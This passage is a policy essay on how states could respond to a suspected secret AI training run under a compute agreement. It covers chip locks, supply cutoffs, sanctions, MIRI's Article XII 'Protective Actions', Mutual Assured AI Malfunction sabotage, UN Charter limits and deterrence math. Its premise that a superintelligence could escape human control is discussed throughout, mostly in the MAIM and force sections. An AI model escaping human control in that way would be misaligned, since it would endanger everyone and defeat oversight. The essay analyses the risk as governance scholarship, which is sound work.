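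Some of the components exist. Nvidia sells chips with "Confidential Computing", which protects data and programs while the chip is using them, and the Institute for Progress thinks stronger versions could support verification. But no rival states are known to hold keys to each other's AI chips.

Even a perfect lock would work only on chips that have it. B's hidden cluster might consist of chips without a lock, either smuggled or made before the agreement. A could then stop B's lawful data centres but not the hidden cluster.

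A might also hesitate to use its key, since B could respond by stopping A's chips. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, because the tool could be abused. If there were five keyholders and chips needed licences from any three of them, the chips would stop only if at least three keyholders refused. No government could then stop the chips alone, a protection that an agreement between only A and B can't offer. However, three allies of B could keep its chips running.

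Kokotajlo's fallback is to put new data centres where the rival could seize them, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This would avoid the need for trustworthy locks, but seizing the data centres would involve force.

### Cutting off supplies

The states that control the supply of chips could refuse to sell B more chips or the machines to make them. They could also stop their companies from renting computing power to B. Only a few governments can do this, because the companies involved are concentrated in a few places. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how the United States and China could tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and could send inspectors to check that they comply.

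These measures take effect at different speeds. A cloud company can close an account within hours, which would stop a run on rented chips. Refusing to sell new chips leaves B with the 10,000 it already has, and hurts B only when it wants to expand or replace them. Refusing to sell chipmaking machines may take years to have much effect.

In April 2018 the US government banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. The US lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors.

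Huawei had more alternatives. The United States restricted its supplies in 2019, and from September 2020 TSMC could no longer make Huawei's advanced processors. Three years later, Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced processor made in China. American suppliers could return if the rules changed, but Huawei would have good reason to keep using a domestic supplier.

Threatening to cut off chip supplies would now put much less pressure on China over a breach, because the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China and says China orders few of those it is still allowed to buy. If the United States breached the agreement, China couldn't cut off its supply of Nvidia chips, but it could withhold minerals and other industrial supplies.

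An agreement could restore leverage by giving each side something to lose. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might replace broad export bans with more targeted controls if they could verify how foreign buyers used chips. A could then sell B chips on condition that B complied, although stopping promised sales would count as a countermeasure. Barnett goes further and would encourage buyers to rent computing power in large data centres instead of owning chips. He wants to make chips easier to track, but suppliers could also switch off rented chips much more easily than they could recover sold ones. B might prefer to build its own chips to avoid that risk.

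### Sanctions on companies and states

Sanctions can go beyond chips to a company's trade and banking, or to the whole economy of the state that protected it. Sanctions on a company make most sense if it hid the breach from its government, because they hurt the company responsible and leave the government free to cooperate. They make less sense if the government ordered the breach, because it can compensate the company or move the work elsewhere.

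A government can announce sanctions in a day and lift them when B complies, but they may take months or years to change anyone's behaviour. Daley suggests writing some sanctions into the agreement, such as suspending access to each other's markets. B would then know the consequences of a breach before committing one.

Sanctions against a large economy invite retaliation. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China habitually accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing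 them. This description is partisan, but any state as important to world trade as China or the United States could do the same.

Sanctions are more likely to hurt a smaller country, provided its main trading partners join in. Russia and China's refusal to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran shows how much sanctions depend on the target's trading partners.

### Suspending obligations or matching the breach

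A could stop declaring its own training runs to B, within the legal limits on countermeasures. It could stop immediately and resume just as quickly. This would put more pressure on B the more B relied on the declarations. B would lose little if it could learn about A's runs from company announcements or spies.

Matching the forbidden run would restore the balance more directly. A could do this alone, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about four months on a cluster like B's, and longer if A had to build the cluster first. A also couldn't convincingly undo the step later, because if it offered to delete its model in return for B deleting its own, neither state could check that the other had done so.

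If the agreement exists because a powerful AI system might escape human control, A's run would add a second dangerous model to the first. If B can copy A's work, the run might also extend B's lead instead of closing the gap. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that much Chinese AI progress depends on ideas copied or leaked from American companies, so the United States could slow China down by slowing itself down. The extent of the leaks is uncertain.

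A race that begins after years of restraint could also be faster than the one the agreement stopped. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes this criticism of the AI Futures Project's plan, which holds back software but lets the total stock of compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033. If B had a hundred times its 10,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 28 hours instead of 117 days. The MIRI draft carries less of this risk because it also restricts chips.

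A could prepare to match the run without carrying it out, by reserving a large enough cluster and getting the data and software ready while staying within the limits. That would shorten the delay if A later decided to go ahead, and B might see the preparations and reconsider. B might also conclude that A was about to exceed the limits, so A would need to explain what it was doing.

### Stronger defences

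A doesn't need a finding, or even much evidence, to repair its own weaknesses. It could use the AI models it already has to look for flaws in its power grid and banks, protect its laboratories better against theft, and prepare for an engineered disease. Installing overdue software updates takes days, while stockpiling vaccines or rebuilding old computer systems takes years. All of this is useful even if the alarm turns out to be false, because criminals and other countries can exploit the same weaknesses.

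Defence has limits even when governments spend heavily on it. The Institute for Progress warns that some AI abilities may favour attackers, because nobody can develop or distribute countermeasures in time. Kokotajlo's group also relies on stronger defences against terrorists who use AI, which Kokotajlo admits is among the less satisfying parts of its plan. Better passwords and vaccines would probably achieve little against a superintelligence that nobody can control, so someone who shares MIRI's main worry should support defence only in addition to stopping the breach.

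### What A could do about B's cluster

The table shows how these options apply to the report of 10,000 H100-equivalents in B. In the first case, A has had one alarm and is about 49 per cent sure of a breach. In the second, A has confirmed that the cluster exists and that B never declared it, but doesn't know what B has used it for.

| Response | Who has to act | Time to take effect | Reversible? | After one alarm | Once the cluster is confirmed |
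|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | A | Hours to days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public accusation | A | Hours | Hardly | No | If B stalls |
| Extra inspection | A or an international body, with B's cooperation | Days | No, inspectors can't forget what they saw | Request it | Insist on it |
| Supervised pause | B, or the country hosting the chips | Hours | Yes | Offer to pay for it | Demand it |
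| Sealing or surrendering chips | B and a custodian | Days to weeks | Yes, unless B destroys them | No | Yes, if the agreement bans undeclared clusters or B has trained in secret |
| Deleting a model | B | Hours, but nobody can verify it | No | No | If there was a forbidden run |
| Withholding chip keys | A | One licence period | Yes | Not available in 2026 | Not available in 2026 |
| Cutting off supplies | The supplying states | Hours for cloud access, months or years for the rest | Partly | No | If B refuses a pause |
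| Sanctions | A and B's trading partners | Months or years | Yes | No | If B refuses a pause |
| Suspending declarations | A | Immediately | Mostly | No | If there is a breach and B won't correct it |
| Matching the run | A | Four months or more | No | No | Prepare, but don't start |
| Stronger defences | A | Days to years | No need | Yes | Yes |

After a single alarm, A should try to find out more without committing itself. It could question B privately, reserve its legal rights and look for a second, independent source of evidence. It might also offer to compensate B for a short pause if the alarm proves false, though a refusal wouldn't prove a breach. A five-day pause would cost about $2.4 million at the rental price used above. Since there is about a 51 per cent chance that B is innocent, A would pay about $1.2 million on average, which is very little compared with the harm of letting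 a secret run finish.

Once A has confirmed that the cluster exists, it should first ask for the pause, because everything else takes longer and B's chips could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. Inspectors could then compare the cluster's logs and electricity use with B's account of the work done there. If the chips had been idle, B could register the site and operate it under monitoring. If they had trained a large model, A would want the chips sealed and B's declared data centres checked more closely, since B might try to run the model there.

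How firmly A can insist depends on the agreement. The undeclared cluster is already a breach under the MIRI draft, but not under A and B's own agreement. Under their own agreement, B could lawfully refuse to pause idle chips, so A would have to rely on offers and on unfriendly steps that break no promise, such as refusing new sales.

If B refuses everything, A has plenty of ways to penalise B for refusing, but none that reliably stops the chips in time. The pause and the inspection need B's consent, the keys don't exist, and sanctions or an export ban might not have much effect within the 117 days that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take. If the run is small enough to tolerate, A can strengthen its defences and keep up the pressure. Otherwise, some people will soon urge A's government to sabotage or bomb the cluster.

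## Could sabotage or force be a justified response?

If State B refuses every request and State A's other measures would work too slowly, A could still sabotage or attack the cluster. Two proposals deal with this situation. Article XII of the MIRI draft would permit such action, within limits, to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The other proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is based on the prediction that rivals would sabotage each other's most threatening AI projects with or without an agreement.

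### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against a state or company when there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A would normally have to try other measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but the draft waives this requirement in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Because B's cluster could pass the training limit in about 28 hours, A could call almost any secret training run time-sensitive.

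A would have to publish a statement, at once or as soon as security allowed, explaining what it was targeting, why, and when it would stop. It could not use the action to take territory or overthrow B's government. It would have to stop when the coalition certified that the dangerous work had ended, when B verifiably gave up or destroyed the hardware, or when A itself decided that the threat had passed. The Executive Council would review the action and could penalise A if the action had been unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

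Protective Actions are only loosely tied to a finding of breach. The Council may recommend them after a finding, but A can act on credible evidence without one. Scher and colleagues hope that the draft's short deadlines will make parties willing to wait for a ruling. Later review is also weak, because the United States or China could veto a ruling against its own strike. In the earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, a majority would decide, and the Council would report to all the parties.

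The draft's presumption that any unauthorised run over its limits aims at superintelligence makes force easier to justify. But A would still have to show that a strike was proportionate, which should be very hard if the resulting model was no more capable than models anyone can download.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang co-founded the AI company Scale. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. A state's rivals would therefore try to disable its project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none should try to gain sole control.

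Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, summarise the steps proposed under MAIM as covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. A rival's fear triggers these steps, so B could keep every promise it had made and still face sabotage. MAIM therefore does not require a finding of breach, or even an agreement.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. They say MAIM describes how states would probably behave anyway, and they suggest ways to make that behaviour less dangerous, such as discussing which projects governments would not tolerate and building data centres far from cities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers mutual threats of sabotage a possible default, but adds that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

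A compute agreement could still be useful under MAIM. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that wary rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. In their view, the threat of sabotage would push states towards verification, which would let them agree on more precise limits.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two accepted exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The first exception won't help A against the United States or China, which could veto the authorisation.

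The second exception doesn't cover a training run, which is only computation on B's own territory. In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, and held that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country didn't qualify. A treaty breach permits countermeasures, but these can't include force.

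A could argue that it was defending itself against an attack that B had not yet made. Many governments accept this if the attack is imminent, but they disagree about what "imminent" means. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must leave "no moment for deliberation". In 2002 the Bush administration argued that this was too strict for an age of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Britain's attorney general took a middle position in 2017, saying that a state could also consider whether it would have another chance to act.

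On the traditional test, A would have to wait until B was about to attack. The British approach helps A more, because B could copy a finished model and A might never get another chance to stop it. But A would still need evidence that B was preparing an attack, and a large training run isn't evidence of that. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by declaring that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, and that self-defence may therefore require pre-emptive action. The parties can write this into their agreement, but under Article 103 of the Charter, their Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty.

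Governments have recently paid less attention to these limits. *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, a critical commentary, argues that American policy since June 2025 has treated the ban on force as optional. Violations can weaken a rule, but they don't change it unless other states accept them as lawful.

The ban also covers threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it would be too. A government that announced it would bomb its rivals' data centres might therefore breach the Charter even without attacking, which is a problem for a strategy based on deterrence.

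The law on sabotage is less clear. A cyber operation that wrecked B's machines would probably count as force, while one that interrupted a training run for a few days probably wouldn't. States disagree about whether the milder kind would violate B's sovereignty. Lawfare reports that Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate binding rule for cyber operations. A breach by B would matter legally here, because A could defend a brief, reversible disruption as a countermeasure.

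### Could B consent in advance?

Under paragraph 8 of Article XII, the parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions and agree that such actions are not aggression. By joining, B would arguably accept in advance that others might attack its data centres.

Consent can make foreign military action lawful, as when a government invites another country's troops to help it. But B would almost certainly object when the attack came, and many lawyers think that an objection at the time overrides earlier consent. The ban on aggression is also a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no treaty can set it aside. Defenders of the clause could reply that an action B has agreed to isn't aggression. The question is unsettled, and B could avoid it by arguing that A's evidence wasn't credible and that B therefore never consented to this particular strike.

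States have given this kind of consent before. In 2000, the African Union's members gave it the right to intervene in any member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, but it has never used that right. In 1960, Cyprus accepted a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey take action with the "sole aim" of restoring the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. The MIRI draft limits the purposes of force much as the Cyprus treaty does, and explicitly forbids permanent occupation.

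The draft cannot provide the consent of a country that never signed it, but Article XII applies to such countries too, and Article XV keeps Article XII in force against states that have left. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says any state credibly moving towards superintelligence would face escalating measures, from sanctions to the seizure or disabling of its hardware. Against an outsider, A would have to rely on the Charter alone.

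### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was due to start operating within months. Israel said that Iraq intended to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that bombing it once it was running would have spread radiation over the city. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA had not found it in breach. The attack therefore resembled MAIM more than a response to a violation.

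Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It said Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions on Israel. Members gave different reasons. The British ambassador said Israel was not responding to an armed attack and had faced no overwhelming need to defend itself. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States objected solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Her reasoning might allow A to justify a strike once B had refused every inspection and pause, whereas B's refusals would make no difference under the British reasoning.

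Researchers still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French staff and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein started a secret programme with far more money and staff. It relied on enriching uranium, which was slower and harder, and Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991.

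Hal Brands and David Palkki, who studied captured Iraqi records, argued the same year that Saddam had long wanted nuclear weapons, partly so he could fight a conventional war against Israel without fearing its nuclear arsenal. Both accounts could be right. Israel may have read Saddam's ambitions correctly and still have turned a vague intention into a serious programme. Nobody can know what he would have done with a working reactor.

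The Osirak strike shows the risk of attacking sites that inspectors can see. If A bombed one of B's declared data centres, B would have good reason to hide the next one. A has no access to lose at B's undeclared cluster, but if A attacked it, B might respond by expelling inspectors from its other sites.

### What the threat of force might achieve

Scher and colleagues at MIRI think an agreement could leave the possibility of force unstated, as many similar agreements do. They included it explicitly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and because written rules might help prevent misuse. A government that expects superintelligence to make it rich and powerful might accept years of sanctions to get it. If it built superintelligence and then lost control of it, no later response would help. Scher and colleagues also warn that honest members might abandon the agreement and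 start racing if they doubted that anyone could stop a cheater.

The deterrent value of such threats is doubtful. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state that gives in to a MAIM threat loses its AI project, which is roughly what it would lose if its rivals carried out the threat. It might as well continue the project and hope they don't act.

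Suppose B would gain 100 units by succeeding and nothing by giving up, and would lose 5 units if sabotage stopped it. If the sabotage had a 10 per cent chance of failing, B would gain on average 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 units by carrying on. To deter B, sabotage would have to make it lose more than about 11 units.

David Abecassis, who helped to write the MIRI draft, makes a similar criticism of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that B would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. That would leave B worse off, but it also means that deterrence depends on A being willing to go well beyond damaging one data centre.

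The case for force also assumes that one state could gain a decisive lead. Wildeford questions this in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Oscar Delaney. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he argues that the United States and China are probably only months apart. They reply that AI systems that do AI research by themselves could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Even then, the leader might not be able to disarm its rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, A would have much less reason to fear domination by B, but just as much reason to fear an AI that B couldn't control.

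### Acting on a mistake

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that American intelligence sees China stockpiling advanced chips and wrongly concludes that China is racing ahead. The chips are for a national cloud service, but Washington orders sabotage, and China retaliates. Intelligence agencies could also miss a real advance. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much of its success to better algorithms, which don't show up in a count of chips.

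Arnold also describes how fear could lead to a first strike. If each side expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. Poor intelligence would be a problem either way, but a government that has promised to sabotage threatening projects will find it harder to wait for better evidence.

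Very high stakes make the problem worse. Suppose A is 49 per cent sure of a breach, as it was after a single alarm, and a strike has a 50 per cent chance of stopping B's project for good. Suppose also that the project would otherwise have a 1 per cent chance of ending in a global catastrophe. The strike would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.49 × 0.5 × 0.01, or about 1 in 400. If the strike had more than a 1 in 400 chance of starting an equally terrible war, it would make the world more dangerous.

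Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent would accept up to about a 1 in 8 risk of war on the same evidence. So the more a government fears superintelligence, the less the "credible evidence" test restrains it, unless the agreement also defines how strong the evidence must be.

### Retaliation

B might strike back, and it might have nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why such weapons normally discourage a first strike. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than

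(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is the cost of acting. If I is 10 and D is 1,000, a country with a 10 per cent chance of disarming its enemy needs a prize worth 9,100. With a 90 per cent chance, it needs only about 122.

The same paper argues that nothing comparable would discourage a race to human-level AI, because the winner would be so dominant that the loser couldn't retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, since sabotage comes before anyone has won. But B's nuclear weapons still work at that stage, so fear of retaliation might deter A from bombing the cluster more than it deters B from using it.

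Covert sabotage seems safer because B may not know who was responsible, but B might guess wrong or assume the worst. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that a rival had compromised its systems, and so overestimate its own strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect covert methods to become less effective as developers improve their security. If so, deterrence would then depend on threats of missile attack, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

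A also cannot easily predict how a rival would react. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that no US government office is currently responsible for working out how to deter attacks on AI projects. The paper recommends that researchers propose how the American response should differ between, for example, the theft of a model and the sabotage of a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja think some vagueness is useful, because a rival that doesn't know exactly where the line is may stay well away from it. But the rival could equally cross the line by accident.

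### What a strike would leave behind

Data centres are easy to hit. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) describes how Iran struck Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026. But destroying B's cluster wouldn't destroy copies of a model that B had stored elsewhere, or the knowledge of the engineers who trained it. B could rebuild within months if it could still get chips.

B could also spread its work over smaller sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of advanced AI, several of which work in more than one place. A campaign against all of them would mean attacking much of a country's computing industry, and could cut off service to hospitals and banks that use the same sites.

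Even if A had a lawful reason to fight, the laws of war would limit its targets to military objectives. Buzatu argues that a commercial data centre may become one if it supports military AI. A site training a general-purpose model for a company would be much harder to classify. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also raises the question of whether civilian technicians at a data centre with military uses could lose their protection from attack.

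### A licence for others

A's rivals can claim any right that A claims. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General rejected unilateral preventive war for this reason, writing that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". Under MAIM, each state judges for itself which projects are threatening, so B could sabotage A's lawful data centres on the same grounds. Rehman and his colleagues call MAIM's threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state seeking total dominance starts the coercion and its rivals are only defending themselves, but a government that was ahead in AI would probably deny seeking total dominance.

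Article XII offers some protection against false motives, since A would have to name its targets and commit to stopping. But A would write that statement itself, and the Iraq war showed how governments can use a finding to support a decision they have already made. The draft would be safer if it required an independent body to confirm the evidence first, at least for physical attacks. Confirmation might take longer than the training run, so the parties would have to accept that some breaches would succeed.

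Some critics would rather reduce the fear that makes states consider attacking. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become more resilient to whatever AI its adversaries build, without trying to slow anyone's development. (Mueller was also one of Rehman's co-authors.) *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make preventive war less likely by convincing rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to dominate them. Neither idea would do much to reassure a government that mainly fears B can't control its AI.

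## Should a finding of breach determine the response?

Suppose the parties to an agreement have formally found that one of them, B, trained a large model in secret. Another party, A, could treat the finding as an instruction to impose a penalty, as permission to choose one, or as one fact among many. It could also treat the breach as a problem to fix together with B. There are serious arguments for each approach.

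### Four answers

The main advantage of a fixed penalty is that B can predict it. B decides whether to cheat long before anyone catches it, so a penalty influences that decision only if B expects it. Governments that choose a penalty afterwards can easily find reasons to be lenient, such as a trade deal or an approaching election. An extreme form of fixed penalty is the "grim strategy" in game theory, in which any breach, however small, permanently ends cooperation. A milder example is a US law that since 1994 has required the president to impose sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers if he determines that it has exploded a nuclear device.

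Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the Executive Council may choose from a range of responses after a finding of breach. Baker and colleagues also leave the choice to governments in their list of escalating steps for ambiguous evidence. This discretion is useful because drafters can't foresee every case, and a careless university and a secret military programme might break the same clause. It also helps A to bargain, because A can't offer to drop a penalty it is obliged to impose.

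Others think A should base its response on what B can now do. They consider a finding neither necessary nor sufficient for a response, because a proven breach may be harmless, B may become dangerous without breaking a rule, and the finding may arrive after the training has finished. Fred Iklé came close to this position in 1961, when he wrote that what counts is the "political and military consequences" of a detected violation. But he also wanted evidence that would "impress the public as authoritative and impartial", as Roberts recalls, because a democracy can't keep up an expensive response without public support. A government may therefore still need a finding to persuade its voters and allies.

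In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) doubt that punishment should have much of a role. They argue that states often break treaties without having decided to, and that solving the problem usually achieves more than penalising the state responsible.

### Why detection alone doesn't deter

Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, first set out his argument in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960). He argued that the risk of detection won't deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He examined four kinds of consequence: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and military measures that go further.

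He expected little from world opinion, partly because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would affect cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might overlook a proven breach to protect a larger policy.

Restoring the balance was also a weak deterrent. Iklé summed up the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". B keeps its advantage if A never notices the breach. If A notices and catches up, B is no worse off than if the agreement had never existed.

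Iklé therefore wanted the injured country to go beyond restoration and build up its forces, so that the cheat might end up permanently weaker. He admitted that this would require a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Such a threat works only if B believes that A will accept both sacrifices.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that belief. Suppose a response takes away B's gain, G, and also imposes a penalty, P. Let q be the chance that A both detects the breach and responds to it, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response. Cheating then pays on average if

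(1 − q) × G > q × P

| Chance of detection | Chance of a response after detection | q | Penalty needed to deter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.27 | More than 2.7 times the gain |
| 100% | 30% | 0.30 | More than 2.3 times the gain |
| 90% | 60% | 0.54 | More than 0.85 times the gain |
| 90% | 100% | 0.90 | More than one-ninth of the gain |

In this example, perfect detection reduces the necessary penalty only slightly, while doubling the chance of a response cuts it by more than two-thirds.

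If A only restores the balance, P is zero, and B can expect to gain from cheating unless detection and response are both certain. In practice, cheating also takes money and effort, because B has to buy chips it can't declare and keep a site secret. Restoring the balance might therefore deter a government that expected to gain little.

The calculation also assumes that A's response takes away whatever B gained, which A can't be sure of doing if B has copied its secret model. If B always keeps the gain, it benefits from cheating whenever G is greater than q × P. Even with a 90 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would then have to exceed 1.1 times the gain if a response were certain, and 3.7 times the gain if the chance of a response were 30 per cent. If the gain is superintelligence, there may be no large enough penalty, and A would have to stop the training before it finishes.

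Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and A and B may estimate them differently. For example, B might underestimate A's willingness to respond.

### What had changed by 2001

When Roberts returned to Iklé's question forty years later, he concluded that the context had changed fundamentally but the problem had "changed hardly at all". Governments had many more ways to respond, having set up specialised compliance bodies for several treaties and learned to aim sanctions at individual companies. The Soviet Union had gone, and the most serious suspects were now much weaker states. Even so, he found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without regime change.

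He also noticed that restoring the balance had become impossible for some weapons. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and didn't want to rebuild them, so it couldn't respond in kind to a secret Russian programme. A state that joined a compute agreement because it feared superintelligence would be in much the same position, since it wouldn't want to match B's forbidden run.

Roberts thought that the major powers' failure to restore compliance in Iraq and North Korea threatened the credibility of the whole arms control system. The invasion of Iraq two years later, over stockpiles that no longer existed, shows that a government worried about looking weak on enforcement may be too ready to act on incomplete evidence. Roberts hadn't called for the invasion, and he described serious drawbacks to the United States acting alone.

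### Are breaches problems or offences?

Iklé pictured a government that calculates whether to cheat. Chayes and Chayes think governments rarely behave like this, because recalculating the value of every rule takes time and staff. Ministries mostly follow standing procedures, and an official who proposes an outright violation has to persuade colleagues who would rather obey. Usually, the government has also shaped the treaty to suit its own interests.

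They concede that nobody can prove that states generally comply. It isn't clear, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt general compliance as a working assumption because it directs attention to the methods officials use to improve compliance. Sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so governments seldom impose them.

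On this view, breaches mostly come from ambiguous rules, a state's lack of capacity, or economic and social changes it can't control. The parties should respond by clarifying the rules, settling disputes, providing technical and financial help, and making everyone's conduct easier to see. They should aim for an "acceptable" overall level of compliance, which may be well short of perfect.

This approach worked under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it could not stop making certain ozone-destroying chemicals by the 1996 deadline. They agreed to a later timetable, restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and, through the World Bank, paid its factories to close. Production ended in 2000. Many breaches of a compute agreement might need similar treatment. If a company hid a training run from a government with only a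 few inspectors, helping that government train more would probably achieve more than sanctions.

Chayes and Chayes also mention that members of the international whaling agreement kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. A compute limit that stayed the same while algorithms improved could fail in the same way.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with their treaties but don't think this shows that enforcement is unimportant. They imagine a school orchestra that has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so the number of mistakes doesn't show that rehearsals are useless. Governments likewise choose which treaties to make, and most treaties require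 little more than what they would have done anyway.

They call the extent to which a treaty changes states' behaviour its "depth". A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it needs heavier punishment. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent promise to cut them by an equal proportion, and each threatens to abandon the treaty if the other cheats. A threat to abandon it for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent. Even a threat to abandon it for ever can't protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because beyond that the immediate gain from cheating outweighs all the later losses. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that a compute agreement can't demand very much either if the only punishment for a breach is to end it.

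In one set of environmental agreements, deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74. This gives the argument some support, although negotiators might add penalties to demanding treaties even if the penalties make little difference.

A duty to declare large training runs is fairly shallow, since the companies could keep training. The MIRI draft is extremely deep because it would stop leading developers from building larger models. Chayes and Chayes are therefore a good guide to late declarations and muddled chip registers, while Downs and colleagues are a better guide to a secret training run under a strict ban.

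A often won't know at first which kind of breach it has found, but it can start with help and move on to punishment. *Paths to Compliance* (2003) contrasts the enforcement school's coercive methods with the management school's problem-solving, and considers both in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first writes to a government it suspects of breaking EU law. It then sends a formal opinion with a deadline, and goes to court only if the government still doesn't comply. Most cases end before reaching court, and fines usually follow only if a government ignores a judgment. A and B could copy this sequence, but no court has similar power over them, and a fast training run leaves little time for written warnings.

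### How sure must A be before it responds?

Deterrence requires a response that B thinks likely. But A may be wrong about the breach, and some mistakes cost far more than others. Let C be the cost of responding when B is innocent, and L the loss that the response would prevent if B is guilty. If p is the probability of a breach, A should respond when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (C + L)

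Suppose a wrongful inspection would do one unit of harm and a justified one would prevent nine. A should then ask for an inspection once it is more than 10 per cent sure of a breach. If a wrongful strike would do nine units of harm and a justified one would prevent only one, A should be more than 90 per cent sure before striking. A single alarm, which left A about 49 per cent sure, would therefore justify the inspection but not the strike.

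No single standard of proof can work for both inspections and strikes. If an agreement required 90 per cent certainty before any response, A could never order the inspections that might give it that certainty. If 10 per cent were enough for any response, nine out of ten strikes at that level of confidence would hit innocent countries.

A might pay an innocent B $2.4 million for a five-day pause. Even if A thought the chance of a breach was only 5 per cent, the offer would be worthwhile if the pause prevented a loss of more than about $46 million.

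Because a government that fears superintelligence would put L very high, an agreement would also need a fixed minimum standard of evidence for force.

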